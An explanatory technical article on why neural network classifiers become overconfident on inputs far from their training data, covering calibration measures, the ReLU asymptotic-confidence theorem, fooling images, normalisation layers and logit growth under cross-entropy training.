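# Why neural networks grow overconfident far from their training data

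## What does it mean for a network to be overconfident far from its training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as medical scans into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The network gives a probability along with its answer, and people tend to read that probability as the chance that the answer is right. A network is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than the rate at which its answers are right.

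Networks show some overconfidence even on inputs that closely resemble their training examples, and it can be much worse on inputs that do not. A digit classifier given a picture of a shirt must still output one of ten digits, but none of its training examples show how much probability it should assign to that digit. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives a medical example in which a diagnosis model stays confident on difficult patients and never flags them for a doctor, so its errors go unnoticed.

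### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's confidence is the largest of these, 0.67.

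Multiplying the same logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0, and raises the top probability to 0.993. The order of the classes stays the same, and the input may hold no more evidence than before. But the gap between the top two logits grows from 1 to 5, and softmax exponentiates that gap to give the ratio of their probabilities, so the leading class goes from 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up to 148 times as probable. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe the two limits in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. As the multiplier grows, all the probability moves to the top class (if there is no tie), and as it shrinks towards zero, the probabilities become equal. Anything that scales up all the logits together therefore makes the network more confident.

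### Checking confidence against results

A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped by similar confidence, and the ECE is the average of the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

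Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is about 0.9, but only 48 (80%) are right, so it is overconfident by 0.10. In the other 40 its confidence is about 0.6, and 26 (65%) are right, so it is underconfident by 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Comparing average confidence (0.78) with overall accuracy (0.74) gives a gap of only 0.04, because the underconfidence in the smaller group offsets part of the overconfidence in the larger one.

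*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a useless model can have a perfect ECE if it ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each class. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which compares the full list of probabilities with the ideal list (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest) and averages the squared differences, so lower is better. In the three-class example, the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 score 0.06 if the top class is right and 0.34 if the second class is. With the logits multiplied by five, a right answer scores almost exactly 0 and the same wrong answer scores 0.66. A digit reader that always outputs one tenth for each digit scores 0.09, well above a perfect reader's score of 0.

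The standard correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it (multiplying the logits by five is the same as setting T = 0.2). Engineers choose T after training by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Scaling never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro report that the method remains the most popular of its kind, but they also describe how it can fail. If the network gets every held-out example right, which can easily happen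 with a small sample, the best-fitting temperature goes to zero and scaling pushes confidence to 1.

A more basic limit is that Guo and colleagues assume the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same source as the training data, or are in-distribution. A temperature fitted on images of digits gives no information about images of shirts. Inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

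### Two reasons to be unsure

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use the digit reader to explain the field's common distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some marks fall between a "1" and a "7", and the uncertainty about them is aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity in the data, which more data would not remove. A picture of clothing should cause epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. Training on labelled clothing could remove it.

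A softmax classifier can learn to express the ambiguity between a "1" and a "7" because its training set contains ambiguous marks with both labels. The training set has no comparable examples for clothing. A single list of probabilities also cannot show which kind of uncertainty it reflects, since an ambiguous digit and a shirt could both produce a probability of one half for "1" and one half for "7".

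Researchers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for several different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) collects definitions based on density, information and variance, and argues that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. It also argues that a common claim, that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not, is misleading about how a model's uncertainty will behave. This matters for overconfidence because a quantity labelled "epistemic" may not grow with distance from the training data, even though epistemic uncertainty should.

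### Three meanings of "far"

Researchers who disagree about whether networks are overconfident far from their training data sometimes mean different things by "far." Pearce and colleagues say that their own results and an earlier proof differ in this way.

ReLU networks are a very common type whose units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) considered what happens when every value in an input is multiplied by the same number. They proved that, under a mild condition and for almost any starting input, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as that number grows without limit. Far, in this proof, means a long way out along a straight line. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because an image's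 input values are pixel values, which have a maximum.

A blurred photograph of a dog is far from the training data in another way, because it is a familiar kind of input that has been altered but still shows a dog. Medical scans vary similarly when image quality or the scanning protocol differs between hospitals, but, as *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes, the class of the target stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, or more loosely dataset shift. Because a correct answer still exists, researchers can measure accuracy and calibration, and the network should still answer, with its confidence falling as fast as its accuracy. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, calibration generally got worse as the alteration grew stronger, though how much worse depended on the method.

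A picture of clothing shown to a digit classifier belongs to a class that was not in the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls this semantic shift and holds that the model should make no prediction. Any digit the model predicts is wrong, so accuracy is always zero and ECE is of little use. It is more useful to measure whether confidence drops, and by how much. In ordinary networks it usually drops, but often by less than one would like.

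There is no sharp line between altered inputs and unknown ones, since a photo of a dog can be blurred until nothing of the dog is left. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task impossible. It reports that some researchers want models to cope with every altered input, while others want a detector to reject the worst ones. Because there is no agreed boundary, the same cautious response to a badly degraded image can count as a failure in one study and a success in another.

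### Too confident, or confident in the wrong order

A network's confidence can be too high in absolute terms, or it can fail to rank unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones, and a network can have either fault without the other. Suppose a network trained to classify digits gives every digit a confidence of 0.99 and every image of a shirt 0.95. As a probability, 0.95 is far too high for a shirt, but a cut-off at 0.97 would still separate shirts from digits perfectly. A second network that gives 0.6 to every input is far less confident about shirts, but its confidence can't be used to detect them.

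AUROC measures how well confidence ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The reader that gives 0.99 to familiar inputs and 0.95 to unfamiliar ones therefore scores 100%, while the one that gives 0.6 to everything scores 50%. A score well below 50% means that unfamiliar inputs tend to get higher confidence than familiar ones.

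Early measurements showed that a network can be far too confident on unfamiliar inputs and still usually rank them below familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high, but the AUROC was 90% because its confidence on real digits was mostly higher still. They concluded that a softmax probability is misleading on its own but useful for comparison. The ranking was much less reliable for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. On text from weblogs, its average confidence was 93% and the AUROC was only 61%. Blog prose is fairly similar to newspaper prose, which makes the two harder to separate.

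Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits and 65.4% on pictures of clothing, with an AUROC of 97.2% for telling the two apart by confidence. On handwritten letters, which look more like digits, its average confidence was 82.1% and the AUROC was 88.3%. On smoothed random noise, its average confidence was only 46.3%. The researchers then adjusted the noise pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise the confidence. The adjusted noise still looked nothing like a digit, but average confidence rose to 100.0% and the AUROC fell to 3.1%, which means the network was nearly always more confident on the noise than on real digits. How overconfident a network appears can therefore depend on whether someone has searched for inputs that make it overconfident.

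Temperature scaling mainly addresses the absolute fault. With two classes, it cannot change the ranking of inputs by confidence, because dividing the logits by T preserves the order of the logit gaps. With more classes, it can reverse the order of some pairs of inputs, but it isn't designed to rank unfamiliar inputs last.

### The fooling images

The problem also became widely known through a search for such inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by artificial evolution. A program made random changes to a population of images, ran a trained network on each new image, and kept it if the network's confidence in some class was higher than for any earlier image. Some runs varied each pixel independently, which produced images like television static. Others evolved a small formula that computes colour from position, which produced regular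 patterns.

Within 50 generations, both methods produced images that a digit reader classified with 99.99% confidence, though no person would take them for digits. The team also tested a larger network, AlexNet, a well-known 2012 design trained on the 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% across the classes. Static images reached a median of only 22%, although they passed 99% in 45 classes. Adding an extra class for fooling images and retraining lowered AlexNet's median confidence on new patterned images to 12%, but did not help the digit reader, even after 15 rounds.

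Newer networks can also be fooled this way. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments. With the original search effort, static reached a median confidence of 26% on AlexNet, 29% on ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) and 95% on ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design also found in language models. When the search ran about six times longer, AlexNet reached 99.9%, so its apparent resistance in 2014 was largely due to the shorter search. ResNet-50 was the most resistant, at 80%. Retraining it on fooling images cut that figure to 3%, but a different search, which starts from a black image and changes one pixel at a time, still reached 99.7%.

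These results show that such images exist and are easy to find, but not how often a network will receive one by accident. The 46% figure for unadjusted noise suggests that images found by searching do not represent ordinary unfamiliar images well.

Nguyen and colleagues offered an explanation that later work has made more exact. A classifier that learns only to tell its classes apart still divides up the whole space of possible inputs, most of which contains no training examples. The region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the region that pictures of lions occupy, so an input deep inside it, far from any boundary with another class, can get high confidence without resembling a lion. To explain why confidence stays high there, they pointed to work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attributed it to networks behaving almost linearly over large stretches of high-dimensional space.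 Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of how probable the input itself is might catch such cases, but Hein and colleagues noted four years later that such models had turned out to assign high probability to some foreign images too.

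## Why does a ReLU network approach certainty as an input is scaled up?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described neural networks as nearly linear. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces and is exactly linear on each one, apart from an added constant. The outermost pieces extend infinitely far. The theorem of Hein and colleagues relies on this structure, and the behaviour it describes is known as asymptotic overconfidence.

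### Straight pieces

An affine function multiplies each input by a fixed number, then sums the results and a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line. A ReLU unit computes an affine function of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so for a given input the unit is either on or off.

For all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units, the network computes the logits with the same formula, Vx + a, where x is the list of input values, V is a matrix with one row of slopes for each class, and a is a list of constants. Units that are off output zero, and units that are on output their sums unchanged, so every layer is affine for these inputs. The logits are therefore affine too, because a chain of affine functions is affine.

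These inputs also form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. This is because each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, so inputs that share its state lie on the same side, and the region is the overlap of these sides. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns, a possibly enormous but finite number. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling all preserve this structure, as does leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

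A very small network shows the pieces. It has one input x, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The first unit outputs x when x is above 0, and the second outputs x − 2 when x is above 2. The logit for A is 0.5 times the first unit. The logit for B is 0.6 times the first unit minus 0.5 times the second. This gives three regions:

- below 0, both units are off and both logits are 0;
- from 0 to 2, the logits are 0.5x and 0.6x;
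- above 2, the logits are 0.5x and 0.1x + 1.

### The last region on a ray

Multiplying an input by a growing number moves it along a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin and passes through the input. Hein and colleagues first show that every ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

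From there on, a single affine formula applies. If α is the scaling factor, each class's logit is α times its slope along the ray, plus a constant. The gap between the class with the largest slope and any rival is therefore α times the difference between their slopes, plus another constant, so it grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the result is the same even if all the logits are falling. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the rival classes). As the gaps grow, each term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

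In the small network, the gap beyond x = 2 is 0.4x − 1. Class B leads until x = 2.5, where the two logits are equal, and class A leads after that. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a temperature of 10.

| x | Logits of A and B | Gap | Confidence | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5 and 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 12.5 and 3.5 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
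| 100 | 50 and 11 | 39 | 1.0000 | 0.98 |

The proof does not use the training data, the labels or the loss, and it also holds for a network with random weights. The training data is relevant only because it is finite, so the ray eventually passes beyond the example farthest from the origin. Training affects how steep the slopes are, and so how soon the confidence gets close to 1.

### The conditions

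Hein and colleagues assume that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, so no two classes' scores change with the input in exactly the same way. Two classes can still have equal slopes along some rays, but those rays all lie on a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. A random direction has zero probability of lying on that surface, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input instead of every input.

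The small network breaks this assumption on its left side. When x is below 0, both rows of V are zero, so the logits stay tied and the confidence is 0.5 however negative x becomes. Hein and colleagues consider such ties hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, but ties do occasionally occur in very small networks. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks with one input and a smooth relative of ReLU, and one of them became flat on one side because all its hidden units switched off there. The assumption is also stricter than necessary. The proof still works if the identical rows are in a region that doesn't extend to infinity, or belong to two classes that both have lower logits than another class.

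The theorem also applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, but many other inputs, such as laboratory measurements, prices and dates, have no fixed maximum.

The theorem proves that the network approaches certainty, which is not always a mistake. Suppose a classifier separates adults from ten-year-olds by height, and the heights in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The logarithm of the odds that a person is an adult then rises in a straight line with height, so a network that extends this line is right to be almost certain at 2 metres. A recorded height of 20 metres is a typing error, but the network would be even more certain that it belongs to an adult. Calling this behaviour overconfidence assumes that inputs very far from the training data mostly belong to none of the known classes. That is usually a reasonable assumption about the world, but the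 theorem does not prove it.

### Why a fixed temperature does not help

Dividing every logit by a temperature T also divides the gaps between logits by T, so a gap that grows linearly still grows linearly, but more slowly. The small network reaches a confidence of 0.95 at x = 10. With T = 10, it doesn't reach 0.95 until x = 77.5, but its confidence at x = 5 falls to 0.52. A higher temperature moves the problem farther out and lowers confidence near the data, where high confidence may be justified.

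Refusing to answer when confidence is below some threshold fails for a similar reason. Scaling up the input enough will raise the confidence above any threshold below 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that preventing the effect seems to require changing the architecture.

### A classifier with the opposite limit

Unlike a ReLU network, a radial basis function (RBF) network of the kind Hein and colleagues analyse becomes uncertain far from its training data. Its logit for each class is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, one centred on each training example. At an input x, each function has the value e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from x to the training example and γ sets how narrow the bell is. Far from every example, all these values are close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

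Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example. Each bump is then at most e^(−γr²) high, so no gap between two logits can exceed A × e^(−γr²), where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. It follows that every class's probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is 2.64. Beyond it, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Making A a hundred times larger increases the distance only to 3.40, because the distance depends on the weights through a logarithm.

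The formula for the RBF network depends on an input's distance from the nearest training example, whereas scaling changes its distance from the origin. An input in a wide enough gap between two clusters of training examples therefore counts as far away for the RBF network, but the ReLU theorem doesn't cover it.

Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) later proved such a result by combining a classifier with a second network that estimates whether an input resembles the training data.

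### How far is far for a ReLU network?

The limiting behavior may appear only at scales too large to matter in practice. The network has so many linear regions that a ray could in principle cross many of them before reaching its last, and the logits could rise and fall along the way.

Trained ReLU networks seem to become nearly linear soon after an input leaves the range of their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks to predict a number from inputs in a limited range, then looked at their predictions along rays that left the range. A straight line fitted these predictions with an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) always above 0.99, across different depths, widths and learning rates. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a ReLU network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 and has a slope of about 6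 at x = 3. Beyond that point it continues as roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27, where the right answer is 36.

Xu and colleagues also prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As an input moves out along a ray, the slope of the prediction approaches a fixed value, and the distance needed to come within an error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. They stress that this result does not follow from the number of regions being finite, which guarantees only that the network becomes linear at some point. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps with squared error. Classifiers are normally trained with cross-entropy, so applying the result to their logits relies on a plausible analogy. If the analogy holds, the gaps between logits start to grow steadily soon after the input leaves the data, and how quickly confidence rises depends on how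 fast those gaps grow.

Hein and colleagues measured this on real classifiers. They multiplied every pixel in images of uniform random noise by the same factor and found the smallest factor at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence. The medians come from 10,000 trials. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 is a 10-class dataset related to CIFAR-100.

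| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

So these networks get close to certainty without much scaling. On MNIST, making the noise 1.5 times as bright was typically enough. The theorem doesn't explain the large differences between datasets, because they depend on slopes and constants that it doesn't specify.

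The result for clipped images is more surprising, because they are valid images and the theorem does not cover them. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a uniform noise image exceed the maximum and are clipped to it, leaving a very bright image with scattered darker specks. Cameras rarely produce such images by accident. On unscaled photographs from other datasets, the same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of only 74% to 80%.

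Training can delay the effect. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about noise, and the median scaling factor needed to reach high confidence rose to 3 × 10^15 on MNIST but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### When only one input grows

Scaling every input together is an artificial way to leave the training data. In practice, one value is more commonly extreme while the rest are ordinary, as when a patient's record contains one very unusual test result, or when a model trained on old records is given a recent date.

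*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) shows that a small change to the proof covers the case where only the date changes. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the results and a constant. Since the other inputs stay fixed, their weighted sum is also fixed and can be added to that constant. This leaves a ReLU network whose only input is the date, and the original theorem applies to it.

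This argument requires the classes to have different slopes in the date. It fails for a network that doesn't use the date, because changing the date can't change its confidence, even if its classes have different slopes in every other input. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) had already proved a version for a single scaled input that includes this condition.

Hoffmann and Klein tested the prediction on brain scans from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They trained a ReLU network on scans from 2005 to 2008 to predict one of three stages of the disease from a scan and its date. Its ECE was 0.10 on other scans from those years, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. The two later test sets are small, with 92 and 11 observations. The patients had also aged, and the network was much worse at telling the stages apart on the later scans, so lost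 accuracy accounts for some of the rise in ECE.

The evidence is clearer in a simulation with ten disease scores, which used a network that also takes each patient's history into account. The same proof applies to this network. Outside the training period, its accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and its ECE was 0.64. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 0.14 + 0.64 = 0.78. That is far too high for a model that is right 14% of the time, but well short of certainty. Most of the miscalibration seems to have occurred because confidence didn't fall when accuracy did.

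### Other measures of uncertainty

Ulmer and Cinà examined three measures of uncertainty besides confidence. Entropy is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. The other two measures need several networks. Class variance measures how much the networks' probabilities differ, and mutual information is the part of the entropy that comes from their disagreement. The networks can be trained separately, or they can be copies of one network with random units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

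Ulmer and Cinà prove that all four measures settle at fixed values as one input grows, provided that every class's logit has a non-zero slope in that input. This is because each network's probabilities settle, and so does anything calculated from them, including their average.

The fixed value can still be high, however. Imagine five networks that each become certain, three of class A and two of class B. The averaged probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67 (the maximum for two classes is 0.69), all of it from disagreement. The entropy stays at 0.67 however far the input goes. If all five networks choose A, it tends to zero. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but it does not determine whether the final level is high enough to flag the input as unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot detect unfamiliar inputs reliably,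 which is fair as a statement about guarantees. They also acknowledge that more work is needed on how variety among the networks affects the final level.

In their tests on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, most methods produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. A set of networks whose training encouraged them to differ showed much less of this. Uncertainty also kept changing along the boundaries between classes, where the logits are nearly tied.

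### Other activations

The proof fails if something stops the gaps between logits from growing, but using a smooth activation function isn't enough to stop them. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. A single GELU unit therefore grows on one side only, but networks usually contain units that face both ways, so a whole network can grow on both sides. Ulmer and Cinà had left GELU as an open question. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks to fit x², and the outputs of 14 grew in a straight line on both sides. These small networks predict numbers rather than classes, but the results suggest that switching to GELU offers little protection.

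Saturating activations such as tanh stop the logits from growing without limit. A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1. As an input is scaled up, nearly every unit in the first layer approaches one end of that range, so the outputs of later layers level off too. Because the logits are bounded, confidence cannot exceed some fixed value below 1.

The ceiling on confidence can be extremely close to 1. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 tanh units, and the weights from each unit to two classes differ by 0.2. The gap between the two logits can then reach 20, which allows a confidence of 0.999999998. Nothing pulls the final level towards an even split between the classes. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a sigmoid network, whose units saturate too. Beyond the data, its output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value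 in training was 9. The output kept climbing past the edge of the data because the units had not fully saturated there.

### Normalisation

Many networks contain layers that rescale their internal values, and the two common types affect the theorem differently. Batch normalisation subtracts an average from each feature and divides by a measure of spread. During training, it computes both numbers from the current batch of examples. At test time it uses stored constants, so the layer multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another. This is an affine function, so the theorem still applies.

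Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the current input's features and divides by their spread, at test time as well as in training. If all the features become ten times larger, so does their spread, and the division cancels the increase. When an input is scaled up by a large factor α, the last hidden layer of a ReLU network is roughly α times a fixed vector. A layer normalisation placed after that layer removes α, so the logits approach values that depend only on the input's direction.

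This also limits confidence, but the limit can be very close to 1. A normalised vector with 768 features has a length of about 27.7 (the square root of 768), before any learned rescaling. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7, and confidence can come within a trillionth of 1.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks that predict a number and are trained to convergence with squared error. They prove that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input, whereas without one, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In their small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with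 layer normalisation soon levelled off.

Training matters as well as architecture. In a finite network without connections that bypass the normalisation, any one setting of the weights gives bounded outputs. But Ziomek and colleagues show that there can be no common bound across all the settings that fit the training data equally well.

Normalisation can also affect confidence on ordinary inputs. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 retrained to work without layer normalisation. They were noticeably overconfident, with an ECE of 0.034, compared with probably 0.019 for the original (the paper prints 0.0019, but with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020). This may be partly because removing the normalisation stopped a few "confidence neurons" from working. These neurons shift all the logits by about the same amount. A uniform shift doesn't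 change the softmax output, so they can affect confidence only by changing the size that the normalisation divides by.

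## How does cross-entropy training inflate confidence?

Training sets the slopes of a ReLU network's logits, and how quickly the network nears certainty as an input is scaled up depends on those slopes. Training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, keeps enlarging the logits even after the network classifies every training example correctly, which raises its confidence.

### A gradient that never reaches zero

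Training lowers the cross-entropy by computing its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit, and adjusting the weights to move the logits in the opposite direction. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

The logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is right, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so training raises the first logit and lowers the other two, although the answer is already correct. If the logits are five times larger, the top probability is 0.993 and the gradient on its logit is only −0.007. No finite logits can make that gradient zero, because softmax never outputs exactly 1.

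If a network classifies every training example correctly, no finite weights minimize the loss. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens the gap between the right class and each rival, which lowers the loss on every example (in this case from 0.41 to 0.007). The network can always do this by multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by the same number.

Contradictory labels would stop this growth. Suppose the same input appears ten times in the training set, seven times with label A and three times with label B. The average gradient is zero when the probability of A is 0.7, which corresponds to a logit gap of 0.85. Guo and colleagues cite the general result that expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The loss therefore favours good calibration if the data show how often the label varies for a given input. But photographs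 rarely repeat, and a large network can fit each one's label separately, so nothing in the training set penalises complete certainty.

### Growth with the logarithm of training time

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. They assumed that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. After t steps of gradient descent, the list of weights is

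w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is fixed and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weight norm (the length of this list, treated as a vector) therefore grows like log t. The direction settles on that of ŵ, the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A similar result holds for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

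The logit gap m grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the gap widens. When m is large, the gradient is about e^(−m), and m grows at a rate proportional to it. Each extra unit of gap then takes about 2.7 times as much training as the one before, so m grows like log t. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, much faster than the error in the weights' direction, which shrinks only like 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly an increase in the norm of the weights, with a slow turn towards the maximum-margin direction.

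In a linear classifier with no bias term, doubling the weights doubles the logit gap at every input. This has the same effect as halving the temperature, and it halves the factor by which an input must be scaled up to reach a given confidence.

The growth also explains why the loss on new data can get worse while accuracy improves. Once the gaps are large, widening them further barely lowers the loss on correct answers, but the loss on a wrong answer is roughly the size of its gap. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, the held-out loss must eventually rise like log t, where t is the number of training steps. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or similar restraints.

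| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

If the wrong answers account for nearly all of the final held-out loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 2 in a million. The network made fewer mistakes at the end than at epoch 50, but its confidence in those wrong answers was much higher.

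### Deep networks

The result for linear classifiers does not automatically apply to deep networks, because their features also change during training. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends it to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and L is their number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind makes the logits eight times larger.

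Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/L). This is slower than in a linear classifier, but the logits scale with the L-th power of the norm, so their gaps still grow like log t. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small training steps. In practice, increasing the step size as the loss falls can speed up the growth, and Lyu and Li used such a schedule to drive the training loss of a digit classifier below 10^(−800).

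Modern networks often have connections that skip layers, or activations that don't scale exactly, so this proof doesn't cover them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that the weight norm still grows without limit if the network follows the scaling rule closely enough. The result assumes two classes and an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when gaps are large. It also requires the training loss to first fall below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from the rule.

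These statements describe the limit of endless training, but the pressure to enlarge the logits also appears in ordinary runs. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates pointed largely in the direction that enlarges the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed that part of each update, the networks still learned and did well on new examples sooner than with ordinary training, so on these tasks, at least, accuracy did not depend on logit growth.

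Squared error does not create the same pressure as cross-entropy. It compares each output with a fixed target, so an output that is too large raises the loss.

### Accuracy improves while calibration gets worse

Guo and colleagues showed this effect in practice in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network from the 1990s had average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. When they trained such a deep network, its test loss began to rise after epoch 250, although its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had become better at classification by making its probabilities less reliable.

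"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" varied one feature of the network at a time. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with depth and with width, even as the error rate fell. Batch normalisation made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but less well calibrated. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, improved calibration, and calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

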